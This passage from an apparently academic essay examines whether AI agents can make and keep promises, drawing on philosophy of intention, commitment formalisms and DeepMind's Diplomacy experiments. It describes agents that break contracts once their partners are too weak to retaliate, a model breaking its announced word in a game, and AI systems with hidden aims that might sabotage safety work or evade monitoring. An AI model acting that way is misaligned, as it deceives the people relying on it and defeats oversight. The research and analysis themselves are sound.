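Excluding rival prices from the decision lets a buying agent keep its promise when a better offer arrives, while still giving safety its full importance. Giving the promise a large weight may seem simpler, but it also makes the promise harder to override for safety. Suppose the agent values an order at $300 and adds $500 for keeping its word. It turns down a rival offer worth $400 but accepts one worth $900. If it added $700 instead, it would turn down both, but it would also go ahead with an order for unsafe goods if it put the harm at less than $1,000.

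The exclusion still needs limits. If a rival's offer would save the buyer from bankruptcy, it is hard to say that the offer doesn't count. Raz allows that an exclusionary reason may exclude only some considerations, so a defender can say that ordinary profit is excluded and ruin isn't. Someone must then decide what counts as ordinary profit, which may involve the same weighing the exclusion was meant to avoid. For a routine commercial promise, though, the limit is usually clear enough, and an agent that follows it doesn't have to reconsider the promise every time a price changes.

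Software can work this way without any grasp of moral reasons. In Yang's system, an operator can limit how long the assistant stays silent. Once that limit passes, the next valid decision must produce a message if outside rules, such as the user's quiet hours, permit contact. The assistant can't put the message off merely by choosing silence again.

### Following through once the benefit is in hand

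In 1983, Gregory Kavka described a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will be in your account by morning, and you are then free to change your mind. You aren't allowed to arrange a penalty for not drinking or use any similar trick.

By tomorrow afternoon you will either have been paid or not, and drinking won't change that, so you will have no reason to drink. Because you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* separates two explanations. One is that no state of mind could count as an intention under these conditions. The other is that you couldn't form the intention rationally, though you might acquire it another way, such as through hypnosis. A developer who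 trains an agent to do whatever it has announced is in a position similar to the hypnotist's.

Some promises have a similar structure. Two farmers need help with the harvest, one this week and the other next week. The second helps the first in return for a promise of help next week. By then, the first farmer's harvest is in. If he is also about to move away, he has no reputation to protect and nothing more to gain by keeping his promise.

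David Gauthier, in "Assure and Threaten" (1994), argues that the farmer should help anyway. Gauthier compares whole courses of action, and receiving help and returning it leaves the farmer better off than if he had never made the agreement. If he wasn't going to return the help, he couldn't sincerely have promised to. The same reasoning supports drinking the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But Gauthier holds that it isn't rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you worse off than if you had never adopted it. Someone whose threat has failed therefore has no reason to carry it out at a loss.

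In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) disagrees about the toxin. By the afternoon you can no longer affect whether you get the million dollars, and drinking is plainly the worse of your remaining options. But Bratman also rejects the view that people should always do what they currently rank highest. He imagines a pianist who dines with a friend before performing each night. The pianist knows that a second glass of wine will spoil the performance and plans to refuse it, but when the friend offers it, the pianist would rather have the wine.

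Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, explains how Bratman takes a position between two views. Resolution is too strict because it doesn't let people respond to a new ranking of their options. Sophistication can't explain why the pianist should refuse the wine although he now prefers it. Bratman instead proposes a no-regret test, which asks how the person will feel when the plan is over. The pianist will be glad he refused the wine and would regret having drunk it. The person with the toxin would regret drinking it but not leaving it alone.

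Bratman has the better argument about the toxin, since tonight's reward gives nobody a reason to be ill tomorrow. But a purely selfish farmer won't regret refusing to help his neighbour, so the no-regret test gives him no reason to help. Gauthier's test does, but only while the bargain leaves him better off than if he had never promised. If hail destroyed his crop after the neighbour had spent a week helping to harvest it, returning the help would leave him worse off, and by that test he could break his promise. Both tests leave out the neighbour's claim to be helped in return, which gives the farmer a reason to follow through that the toxin drinker doesn't have.

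An agent that always picks the act that is best from now on therefore behaves differently depending on what it counts as best. If it counts only its own future returns, it will break a promise whenever keeping it would reduce those returns more than breaking it would. Anyone who knows this will rely on the agent's word only when those returns favour keeping it. If the agent can foresee its own choices and is honest, it will refuse to promise, or promise only what it expects to want later. But if it also counts the promisee's claim, as the woman who found her note about the ladder did, the promise changes which option is best, so the agent can keep it without following a plan it now thinks is worse.

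### A weekly order

Suppose a buying agent promises a supplier an order every week. The supplier gains $200 if it prepares and the order comes, and loses $600 if it prepares and the order doesn't come. If p is the chance of an order, preparing pays when:

200p − 600(1 − p) ≥ 0, so p ≥ 0.75

A prepared order is worth $300 to the buyer, and an unprepared one is worth nothing. A rival offers the buyer a deal worth $400 in 30% of weeks, a deal worth $900 in 10%, and nothing in the other 60%. The buyer can use only one supplier a week and sees the rival's offer after its regular supplier has prepared.

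If the agent takes the best offer each week and the supplier still believes the promise, the buyer's average is:

0.6 × $300 + 0.3 × $400 + 0.1 × $900 = $390

The supplier receives only 60% of the orders, well below the 75% it needs. Once it realises this and stops preparing, the buyer has only the rival offers:

0.6 × $0 + 0.3 × $400 + 0.1 × $900 = $210

Now suppose the agent tells the supplier from the start that it will order every week except when it has an offer worth $900 or more. The supplier can expect an order in 90% of weeks, so it prepares, and the buyer averages:

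0.9 × $300 + 0.1 × $900 = $360

The supplier's averages are calculated the same way. For example, under the stated exception the supplier makes an average of 0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $600 = $120 a week.

| Buyer's policy | Buyer's weekly average | Supplier's weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| Replan every week, supplier believes the promise | $390 | −$120 |
| Replan every week, supplier no longer prepares | $210 | $0 |
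| Keep the promise except for a $900 offer | $360 | $120 |
| Keep the promise without exception | $300 | $200 |

Replanning earns the buyer $30 a week more than the stated exception while the supplier is fooled, and $150 a week less once the supplier notices. It earns more overall only if the supplier stays fooled for more than five-sixths of the time, or at least 44 weeks in a year. A supplier that expected an order every week and didn't receive four in ten would probably notice much sooner. But a buyer with many suppliers available could move on to another each time one noticed, and deception would then be more profitable.

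A forward-looking agent might keep the promise without caring about the supplier. Taking a $400 offer instead of a $300 order gains it $100, but costs it $150 for every later week in which the supplier refuses to prepare. If it expects to lose even one such week, it should place the order. In the last week of the arrangement, it has no later weeks to lose, so by the same calculation it should take the $400.

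The result of Gauthier's test depends on what counts as one plan. Over the whole arrangement, the buyer does better by keeping the promise with its exception than by never promising ($360 rather than $210). But if each week's promise is a separate plan, the buyer would have been $100 better off promising nothing in a week with a $400 offer, so under the test it may break that week's promise. The supplier has prepared the same goods however the plans are counted.

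The $900 exception isn't the best arrangement for the two parties together, because taking that offer gains the buyer $600 but leaves the supplier $800 worse off than if the order had come. If the buyer had to ask for a release after the supplier prepared, they couldn't agree on a price, since the buyer would pay at most $600 and the supplier would want at least $800. If the offer arrived before the supplier prepared, a release would cost the supplier only its $200 profit, so any payment between $200 and $600 would leave both better off. Early warning can therefore let the parties agree to a change of plan and avoid a costly breach.

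These averages leave out the costs of bargaining and finding suppliers, and the risk that several bad weeks in a row will put a small supplier out of business. Above all, they leave out what the buyer owes the supplier. In a week with a $400 offer, the replanning buyer gains $100 by breaking a promise the supplier relied on, though the supplier neither released the buyer from the promise nor agreed to the risk. This would be a breach even if the supplier never found out and the buyer kept collecting its $390 forever. A larger gain wouldn't excuse it either, because the buyer may not weigh the supplier's claim against its own profit.

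When the buyer uses the stated exception, the supplier loses the same $600, but it accepted that risk knowing the odds, and it earns $120 a week on average. The supplier would have a complaint if the buyer had said only that it might skip a week for an "exceptional" offer and then decided each week what was exceptional. The buyer could then call a $400 offer exceptional to get the extra $100, so the exception needs a figure that the buyer can't change alone.

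## Making the norm guide an agent whose intentions shift

A buying agent's $900 exception protects its supplier only if something makes the agent respect it in a week when it gets a $400 offer. In people, a settled intention usually does this. An agent that replans every week needs a substitute, which could be a public record of what it owes, punishment by the agents it deals with, a mechanism that leaves it no other option, or a disposition it acquired in training.

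### Why nobody could check messages defined by mental states

Software designers ran into the problem of unobservable intentions long before language models. In the late 1980s and 1990s, they created languages that agents could use to exchange messages. In KQML, which came out of a US defence research programme, an agent that told another a fact was reporting what was in its own store of knowledge. Arcol, from France Télécom, set conditions on the sender's state of mind. An agent could inform another of a fact only if it believed the fact and could establish that the other agent didn't.

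These conditions ruled out some ordinary exchanges. Two agents that have haggled over a price may want to finish by restating it ("Okay, so the price is $5"), but Arcol didn't allow this because the other agent already believed that was the price. Arcol also required sincerity, which nobody can take for granted in a negotiation. Neither language had a message type for promising, since every basic message either stated or requested something.

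The rules were also impossible to enforce. Suppose an agent says it is raining when it isn't. An inspector can't tell whether it broke the rules without knowing whether it believed what it said. Most programs have no list of beliefs to look up, and two programs with identical lists may still act differently. If the inspector relies on the designer's documentation instead, a designer can make any agent compliant by adding a comment to its code. Singh (1999) concluded in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that such rules don't suit independently built agents, because nobody can determine their beliefs and intentions in a uniform way.

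The difficulty remains with language models. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out that methods meant to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity fail to generalise even to negated sentences. He expects finding intentions this way to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

### A record of who owes what

Singh's alternative was to define messages by the public commitments they create. A public commitment is a recorded obligation of one party to another, defined by what the parties said and did. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes it as:

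c = C(x, y, G, p)

Here x is the debtor, y is the creditor, and p is the condition that x owes it to y to bring about. G is the context group, the organisation or community whose rules apply and which settles disputes. Whether p has come about depends on the facts in the world, unless p is about someone's state of mind. Singh distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, an assistant that promises to refund a customer owes something different from one that promises to satisfy the customer.

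Later versions also state what must happen before the debtor has to act. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a commitment has the form C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), meaning that the debtor will bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Suppose a buying agent promises to pay for 100 chairs by Thursday if they arrive by Monday. The commitment then passes through states like these.

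| Event | State of the commitment |
|---|---|
| The buyer makes the promise | Active, conditional on delivery |
| The chairs arrive on Monday | Active, with payment now owed |
| The buyer pays by Thursday | Satisfied |
| The chairs don't arrive by Monday | Expired |
| The supplier releases the buyer | Terminated |
| The buyer cancels before delivery | Terminated |
| The buyer cancels after delivery | Violated |

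The rule for early cancellation is too lenient for most promises. A buyer that cancels on Sunday night, with the chairs already on the lorry, has surely wronged the supplier. Singh's ontology can deal with this because the group's policies can forbid cancellation, allow it at will, or allow it only in certain circumstances, such as after the debtor has cancelled a related commitment. A commitment that the debtor may cancel at will is only a plan, even if it is in a public register.

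Unlike cancellation, release can come only from the creditor or the context group. A debtor can also delegate a commitment to another agent, and a creditor can assign its claim to someone else. In Singh's account (2019, in *Service-Oriented Computing*), the original debtor stays ultimately responsible after delegating. Under the same rule, a firm would remain answerable for a promise after it replaced its assistant.

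None of this requires the debtor to have any intention, let alone a lasting one. Singh contrasts public commitments with the private kind researchers discussed in the 1970s, when some recommended "least-commitment planning", which means keeping as many options open as possible for as long as possible. That is sensible for a planner, but a promisor must let the public commitment rule out some of those options.

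Recording an agent's open commitments doesn't by itself make the agent close them. Later commitment languages translate into database queries, so a firm could retrieve every open commitment and show them to its agent each time the agent plans. But a running list of pending tasks barely helped the agents that Liu and Gabriel tested. An agent can see from the list what it owes, but something else has to make it act on the entries.

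The record gives the supplier a claim, a named debtor and the power to waive the debt, and the supplier can prove all three. Together they have the structure of a promise, even if the agent pays only because payment is next on its list. The record can also include promises that nobody meant to make. A bidder at an auction owes the price even if he never intended to pay, and an assistant's careless "I'll refund you" could be recorded as a commitment too. The group's rules must therefore specify which agents may create which commitments, just as a firm limits what its sales staff can sign.

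### Promises without obligations

*A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) describes promises for artificial agents without most of this structure. It defines a promise as a documented, apparent intention that someone other than the promisor can see. For example, the coloured bands on a resistor are a promise by whoever vouches for the component that its resistance will be within 5% of 500 ohms.

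Bergstra and Burgess use the word "apparent" in their definition because a document can't show the intention behind it. They distinguish five cases and count all of them as promises: the promisor may hold a lasting intention, hold it only while speaking, have no intention either way, secretly intend something incompatible, or be saying something that everyone can see is false. Cicero's messages were often of the second kind. The third kind covers the assistant with no plan either way, a case that Marsili's definition of lying left unclear.

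They give trust the role that most theories give obligation. Each agent that knows of a promise judges for itself whether the promisor kept it, then raises or lowers its trust in the promisor. They think most promises can be explained without obligations, which they consider a poor basis for technology because computers can't feel ethical responsibility. But they don't deny that promises can create obligations, and they accept that a witness's oath can't be understood without obligation.

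This is a practical way to choose suppliers, but it makes promises too easy to withdraw. If a promisor makes a second promise that is incompatible with the first, Bergstra and Burgess count the first as withdrawn. A buying agent could withdraw its weekly order by promising the same money to a rival supplier. The original supplier would trust the agent less but have no say in the withdrawal. In Singh's system, the agent would need a release or a policy that allowed it to cancel.

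The theories also differ about lost records. Bergstra and Burgess say that a promise turns back into a mere intention if all documentation and knowledge of it disappear. This seldom happens among people, because the promisee remembers. But two software agents can both lose their memory of a deal in the same system update, and it would be strange if the update also cancelled the debt between their owners.

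If the only consequence of breaking a promise is a loss of trust, the promisor's behaviour depends on how much it needs to be trusted. An agent will be careful if it deals with the same few partners for years, but it has little reason to be if it can change its name after every breach.

### Punishing broken agreements

An agent that is punished for breaking an agreement can lose more than trust. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game Diplomacy*, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested punishment in the game that Cicero played. Their agents made formal contracts instead of using ordinary language, and each contract covered only the next turn, so the researchers could tell exactly when an agent had broken one.

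The agents negotiated under one of two protocols. In the simpler one, two agents could agree to peace, which barred each from attacking the other's units or supply centres. In the other, agents proposed contracts that set exact moves for both sides, and each agent then chose one of the contracts on offer. Two agents had a deal only if they chose the same contract. The agents decided what to propose or accept by simulating how the game might go under different contracts.

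Agents that always kept their contracts did better than agents that couldn't communicate. They won up to 2.49 times as often when they could agree on exact moves, and up to 56% more often when they could agree only on peace.

The researchers then introduced agents that broke contracts. A Simple Deviator agreed to a contract and then chose its moves as if the contract didn't exist. A Conditional Deviator assumed its partner would keep the contract and looked for the move that best exploited this. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

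Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, also tried to make it lose. An ordinary agent chooses moves to increase its own estimated chance of winning, V(self), while a Sanctioning Agent that has been cheated chooses moves to increase:

V(self) − V(deviator)

Suppose one move gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 15%, while another gives the agent 18% and the deviator 8%. The first move scores 5 (20 minus 15) and the second scores 10 (18 minus 8), so the agent picks the second, lowering its own chance by two percentage points to lower the deviator's by seven. DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy* describes such an agent as "an opponent with a grudge". When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than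 the Sanctioning Agents did.

Finally, the researchers built a Learned Deviator that kept all its contracts until it could gain enough by breaking one and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They ran over 40,000 games for each combination of gain and weakness thresholds, and chose the pair with which the agent won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. The table shows the results.

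| Result for the Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% more | 1.0% more |
| Average turn of its first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a breach that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions therefore made an agent with no concern for its word keep almost all its contracts. It needed no lasting intention to do so, because it could check each turn whether a breach would benefit it. But it broke its word when the stakes were highest and its partners were weakest. Kramár and colleagues note that some human players also keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. A promisee who can't retaliate, such as a single customer of a large firm, has little protection against such a promisor.

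Sanctions let a promisor do without stable intentions only if the agents imposing them have a stable disposition. The Sanctioning Agents had to go on punishing a deviator for the rest of the game, even when this reduced their own chances of winning. An agent that chose whatever served it best each turn would often leave the breach unpunished, for the same reason that Gauthier thinks it irrational to carry out a failed threat when doing so makes one worse off. The researchers built in the disposition to punish, and they acknowledge that agents that could learn might drop it if it put them at a disadvantage.

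The experiment also doesn't show how a sanction would change a deployed assistant's behavior. The Learned Deviator improved because the researchers adjusted its thresholds between games. If a customer leaves after an assistant breaks a promise, nothing in the model changes unless its developer retrains it or someone records what happened. The firm bears the loss and can respond by fixing the assistant. In practice, such sanctions give agents a reason to keep promises only indirectly, by giving firms a reason to build agents that do.

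### Leaving the agent no choice

The agents that always kept their contracts in Kramár and colleagues' study had no choice. After an agent agreed to a contract, the software gave every move that would violate it a probability of zero and scaled up the rest:

new probability of a permitted move = old probability ÷ total old probability of all permitted moves

Suppose an agent would attack with probability 0.5, hold its position with probability 0.3 and retreat with probability 0.2. If it agrees to peace, the probability of attacking drops to 0, and the other two are divided by their sum, 0.5, so holding rises to 0.6 and retreating to 0.4. The agreement doesn't change the agent's underlying preference for attacking, but it prevents the agent from acting on that preference.

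Commercial versions use smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A buyer could lock $300 in such a program, which would pay the supplier when the courier confirmed delivery. The supplier would still get the money even if the buyer's agent forgot the deal or came to prefer a rival. Of the four substitutes, this one requires the least from the agent, which only has to agree once. Calling a scheduler to send a promised reminder is a small example of the same idea.

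An agent in this position may still keep its word even though it can't break it, because people often keep promises by arranging things so that they can't easily fail. A tenant who sets up a standing order pays the rent she promised even in months when she forgets about it. Parfit's young Russian went further when he signed a document that would give away his land whatever he later wanted. In both cases the promisor's own earlier choice leads to the performance. Someone locked in at home by other people hasn't kept a promise to stay there, because their own choice didn't keep them there.

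So it matters who installed the mechanism and why. An agent that locks up the $300 because it promised to pay is using the program to keep its promise. In Diplomacy, the researchers imposed the restriction, but each agent chose which contracts to enter, and its agreement made the restriction apply. That is enough to say that the agents kept their agreements, but it doesn't show that having agreed mattered to them, because the evidence for that would come from occasions when they could have done something else.

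Automatic performance also prevents the agent from responding to good reasons for not performing. If the chairs turn out to be dangerous, a program that checks only for delivery will pay anyway. Singh criticises distributed databases for similarly treating commitments as irrevocable and hard-wired. A designer can add exceptions and let the supplier return the money, but each addition needs an input the program can check. The mechanism therefore suits payments better than promises to do careful work, which no simple signal can confirm.

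A program can control only some actions. The locked $300 guarantees payment for a delivery, but it doesn't make the buyer place an order next week. Bergstra and Burgess discuss the opposite case, citing a view of digital currency in which payments are autonomous acts that nobody can be obliged to make. On that view, a promise to pay only assures the other party that the payment could go through if the payer wanted it to.

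### Training the disposition

A developer can also try to train a model to give weight to its promises. If the training works, the model has this disposition in every new conversation. The disposition comes closest to what the woman with the ladder had when she found her note.

Developers already publish relevant norms. The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 lists keeping commitments among the widely shared values that Claude should respect by strong default. The September 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, requires models working on their own to stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. This prevents an agent from doing more than the user accepted, but an agent can stay within its scope and still not deliver what it promised.

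A published norm isn't evidence of how a model behaves. Claude Opus 4.6, released a month after Anthropic's constitution, still broke its word in some rounds of Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, and it had usually planned to. The researchers had told it to maximise its outcomes in a game, so it may have treated its announcements as moves in that game. That would still show that its disposition to keep its word gives way to conflicting instructions.

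Fleig-Goldstein offers a way to describe how far such a disposition goes. He argues that conformity to a norm doesn't show commitment to it, since a system can conform because nothing has yet tempted or hindered it. A driver can also be committed to obeying the speed limit and still break it, which is why it makes sense to blame him. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, a system shows commitment by continuing to do as well as its circumstances allow when they change, adapting its methods if necessary. He calls this a meta-reflective capacity.

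His simplest example is arithmetic. If a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it would often agree and apologise. GPT-4 kept answering 6 under the same pressure, which he takes as a sign of a real but limited commitment to getting sums right. He contrasts this with image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when corrected, and then drew another.

This account suits agents that replan. An agent committed to sending a quote by Friday doesn't have to keep the plan it made on Monday. If the price database goes down on Thursday, a committed agent finds the prices elsewhere or asks a colleague. Constant replanning helps, provided every new plan still aims to get the quote out on time. Fleig-Goldstein argues that the ability to replan in this way plays the role that intentions play in Bratman's theory, because it keeps a plan going despite obstacles and fills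 in the details as opportunities arise.

He also compares the strength of commitments. One system is more committed than another if the conditions under which it fails are only some of those under which the other fails. For example, an assistant that misses its promised quotes only when a bigger customer writes is more committed than one that misses them then and also in very long conversations. If a third assistant fails only when its calendar is full, nobody can rank it against the first, because neither one's failure conditions include the other's.

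The same method can separate a weak commitment from a promise with an exception. Fleig-Goldstein imagines two vegans who both eat meat when starving on a desert island. One thinks it's wrong but can't resist, and the other thinks survival is a legitimate exception. Training in self-control might change the first vegan's behavior but wouldn't change the second's. If an agent skips a promised order to take a $400 offer, a developer could place the promise prominently in its context and run the case again. If the agent now orders, it hadn't been giving the promise enough weight. If it still takes the offer, it may be following a rule with an exception that it never told the supplier about.

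This test is difficult to use for promises because the experimenter chooses the goal, and an assistant that overcomes every obstacle to sending quotes may be committed to sending them whether or not it promised to. To find out whether the promise made a difference, the experimenter would have to create the same obstacles for a control group that received no promise.

Fleig-Goldstein also accepts that a system can be committed to something merely as a means, so a machine that recycles only to seem virtuous is still committed to recycling. He even allows that a toaster that went out and found its own bread would be committed to making toast. By this standard, a cautious deceiver that keeps small promises to gain trust is committed to keeping them, up to a point. The promisee needs to know where that point is, but Fleig-Goldstein admits that no set of tests can show how the system will behave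 in untried conditions.

For this reason he doesn't treat every committed system as responsible. A responsible agent's failures must come from limits people will excuse or forgive. Losing a grant excuses an author for dropping a joint paper, but taking up Lego as a hobby doesn't. He suggests excusing limits that an agent can't reasonably improve, forgiving those it can, and treating an agent that can't improve enough as incompetent. An assistant that keeps missing quotes for the same reason, apologising each time, would be incompetent by this standard, so its apologies wouldn't make it a promisor anyone could blame.

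Even so, of the four substitutes, only a trained disposition could make the promise itself a reason for the agent to do what it promised. Records, sanctions and locks can all get an agent to keep a promise even if it doesn't care that it made one. A trained disposition is also the hardest of the four to verify, because a developer has to infer it from tests.

### Deals between developers and AI systems

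These differences matter for a recent proposal in AI safety. In 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris suggested that developers might make deals with AI systems that secretly have aims of their own. A system might reveal those aims, or do useful safety work, in return for something it wants. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein had argued in 2024 that giving AI systems the right to make contracts and own property would give them less reason to come into conflict with people.

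An AI system's promise hardly matters if the system does its part first and the developer pays after checking the work, because then the system has to trust the developer. The promise matters when the developer can't check in time. For example, safety research may contain deliberate flaws that take years to surface, and a promise not to evade monitoring covers every later opportunity to do so.

For such promises, a record can establish what the system agreed to, but the run that agreed may not be the run that later gets the chance to break the promise. Preventing all evasion would be ideal, but a developer who could do that wouldn't need the promise. Withholding payment deters a system only while it expects to need the payment more than what it would gain by breaking the deal.

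The Learned Deviator kept nearly all its contracts while the other players could punish it, and broke them when they no longer could. A long history of kept deals with an AI system would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave when people had less power over it. The system would then need a disposition to keep deals that doesn't depend on the balance of power, and developers don't yet know how to confirm that a system has one.

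### Whether a reliability figure would do instead

An engineer might object that none of this needs the language of promises. The supplier in the earlier example should prepare if the chance of an order is at least 75%, so it needs an accurate estimate of that chance from the buying agent. Making the estimate doesn't require anyone to decide whether software can owe anything, and the estimate improves with more data. Calling the agent's statements promises may even do harm by encouraging people to trust it as they would a person.

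One weakness of the figure is that an average hides which promises an agent breaks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 promises, of which 990 are worth $10 each to the promisees and ten are worth $5,000 each. If it keeps all the small ones and breaks all the large ones, it is 99% reliable but delivers only about 17% of the value it promised:

(990 × $10) ÷ (990 × $10 + 10 × $5,000) = $9,900 ÷ $59,900 ≈ 17%

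The engineer can answer this by publishing separate figures for large and small promises. Bergstra and Burgess also object that users given a probability may ask how the speaker arrived at it, and they seldom have the information to check. A user who relies on a promise can simply trust the maker less if the product disappoints. But a published test record could supply the missing information, so neither objection rules out replacing promises with figures.

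However, a figure can't give the promisee a claim. Suppose a firm says that its assistant sends 98% of quotes on time, then sends 980 out of 1,000 on time. The 20 customers who didn't get a quote on time have no claim against the firm, because its forecast was correct. If the firm had promised each customer a quote by Friday, it would owe each of those 20 an explanation, a late quote or compensation, however good its average was.

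A promise also gives the promisee something to waive, unlike a probability. If a customer no longer needs the quote, she can release the firm from its promise, and the assistant can spend Friday on something else. If the firm had only given her a 98% chance of getting the quote, she could say she had lost interest, but the firm would decide what to do. According to Owens, the power to make that decision is much of what she wanted from the promise. A release also helps an agent that replans, because it lets the agent change its plan without wronging anyone.

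The engineer may reply that a claim against a chatbot is worth nothing, because a chatbot can't pay compensation and may not understand the complaint. That is a good reason for a person or firm to owe what the assistant promises. Customers can still use the assistant's reliability figure to decide whether to rely on it, and the firm can use the figure to decide which promises it can afford to let the assistant make. A firm whose assistant is 98% reliable could promise every customer a quote by Friday or $50, and expect to pay about $1 per customer.

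The engineer's case is much stronger when nobody else is answerable for an agent. An anonymous program may have no owner to complain to, no locked funds and no group that enforces its commitments. Its user may still see the words "I promise" and a perfectly formed commitment in the log. But unless the program itself can owe her something and answer for it, the most useful thing she can have is a good estimate of whether it will do what it says.
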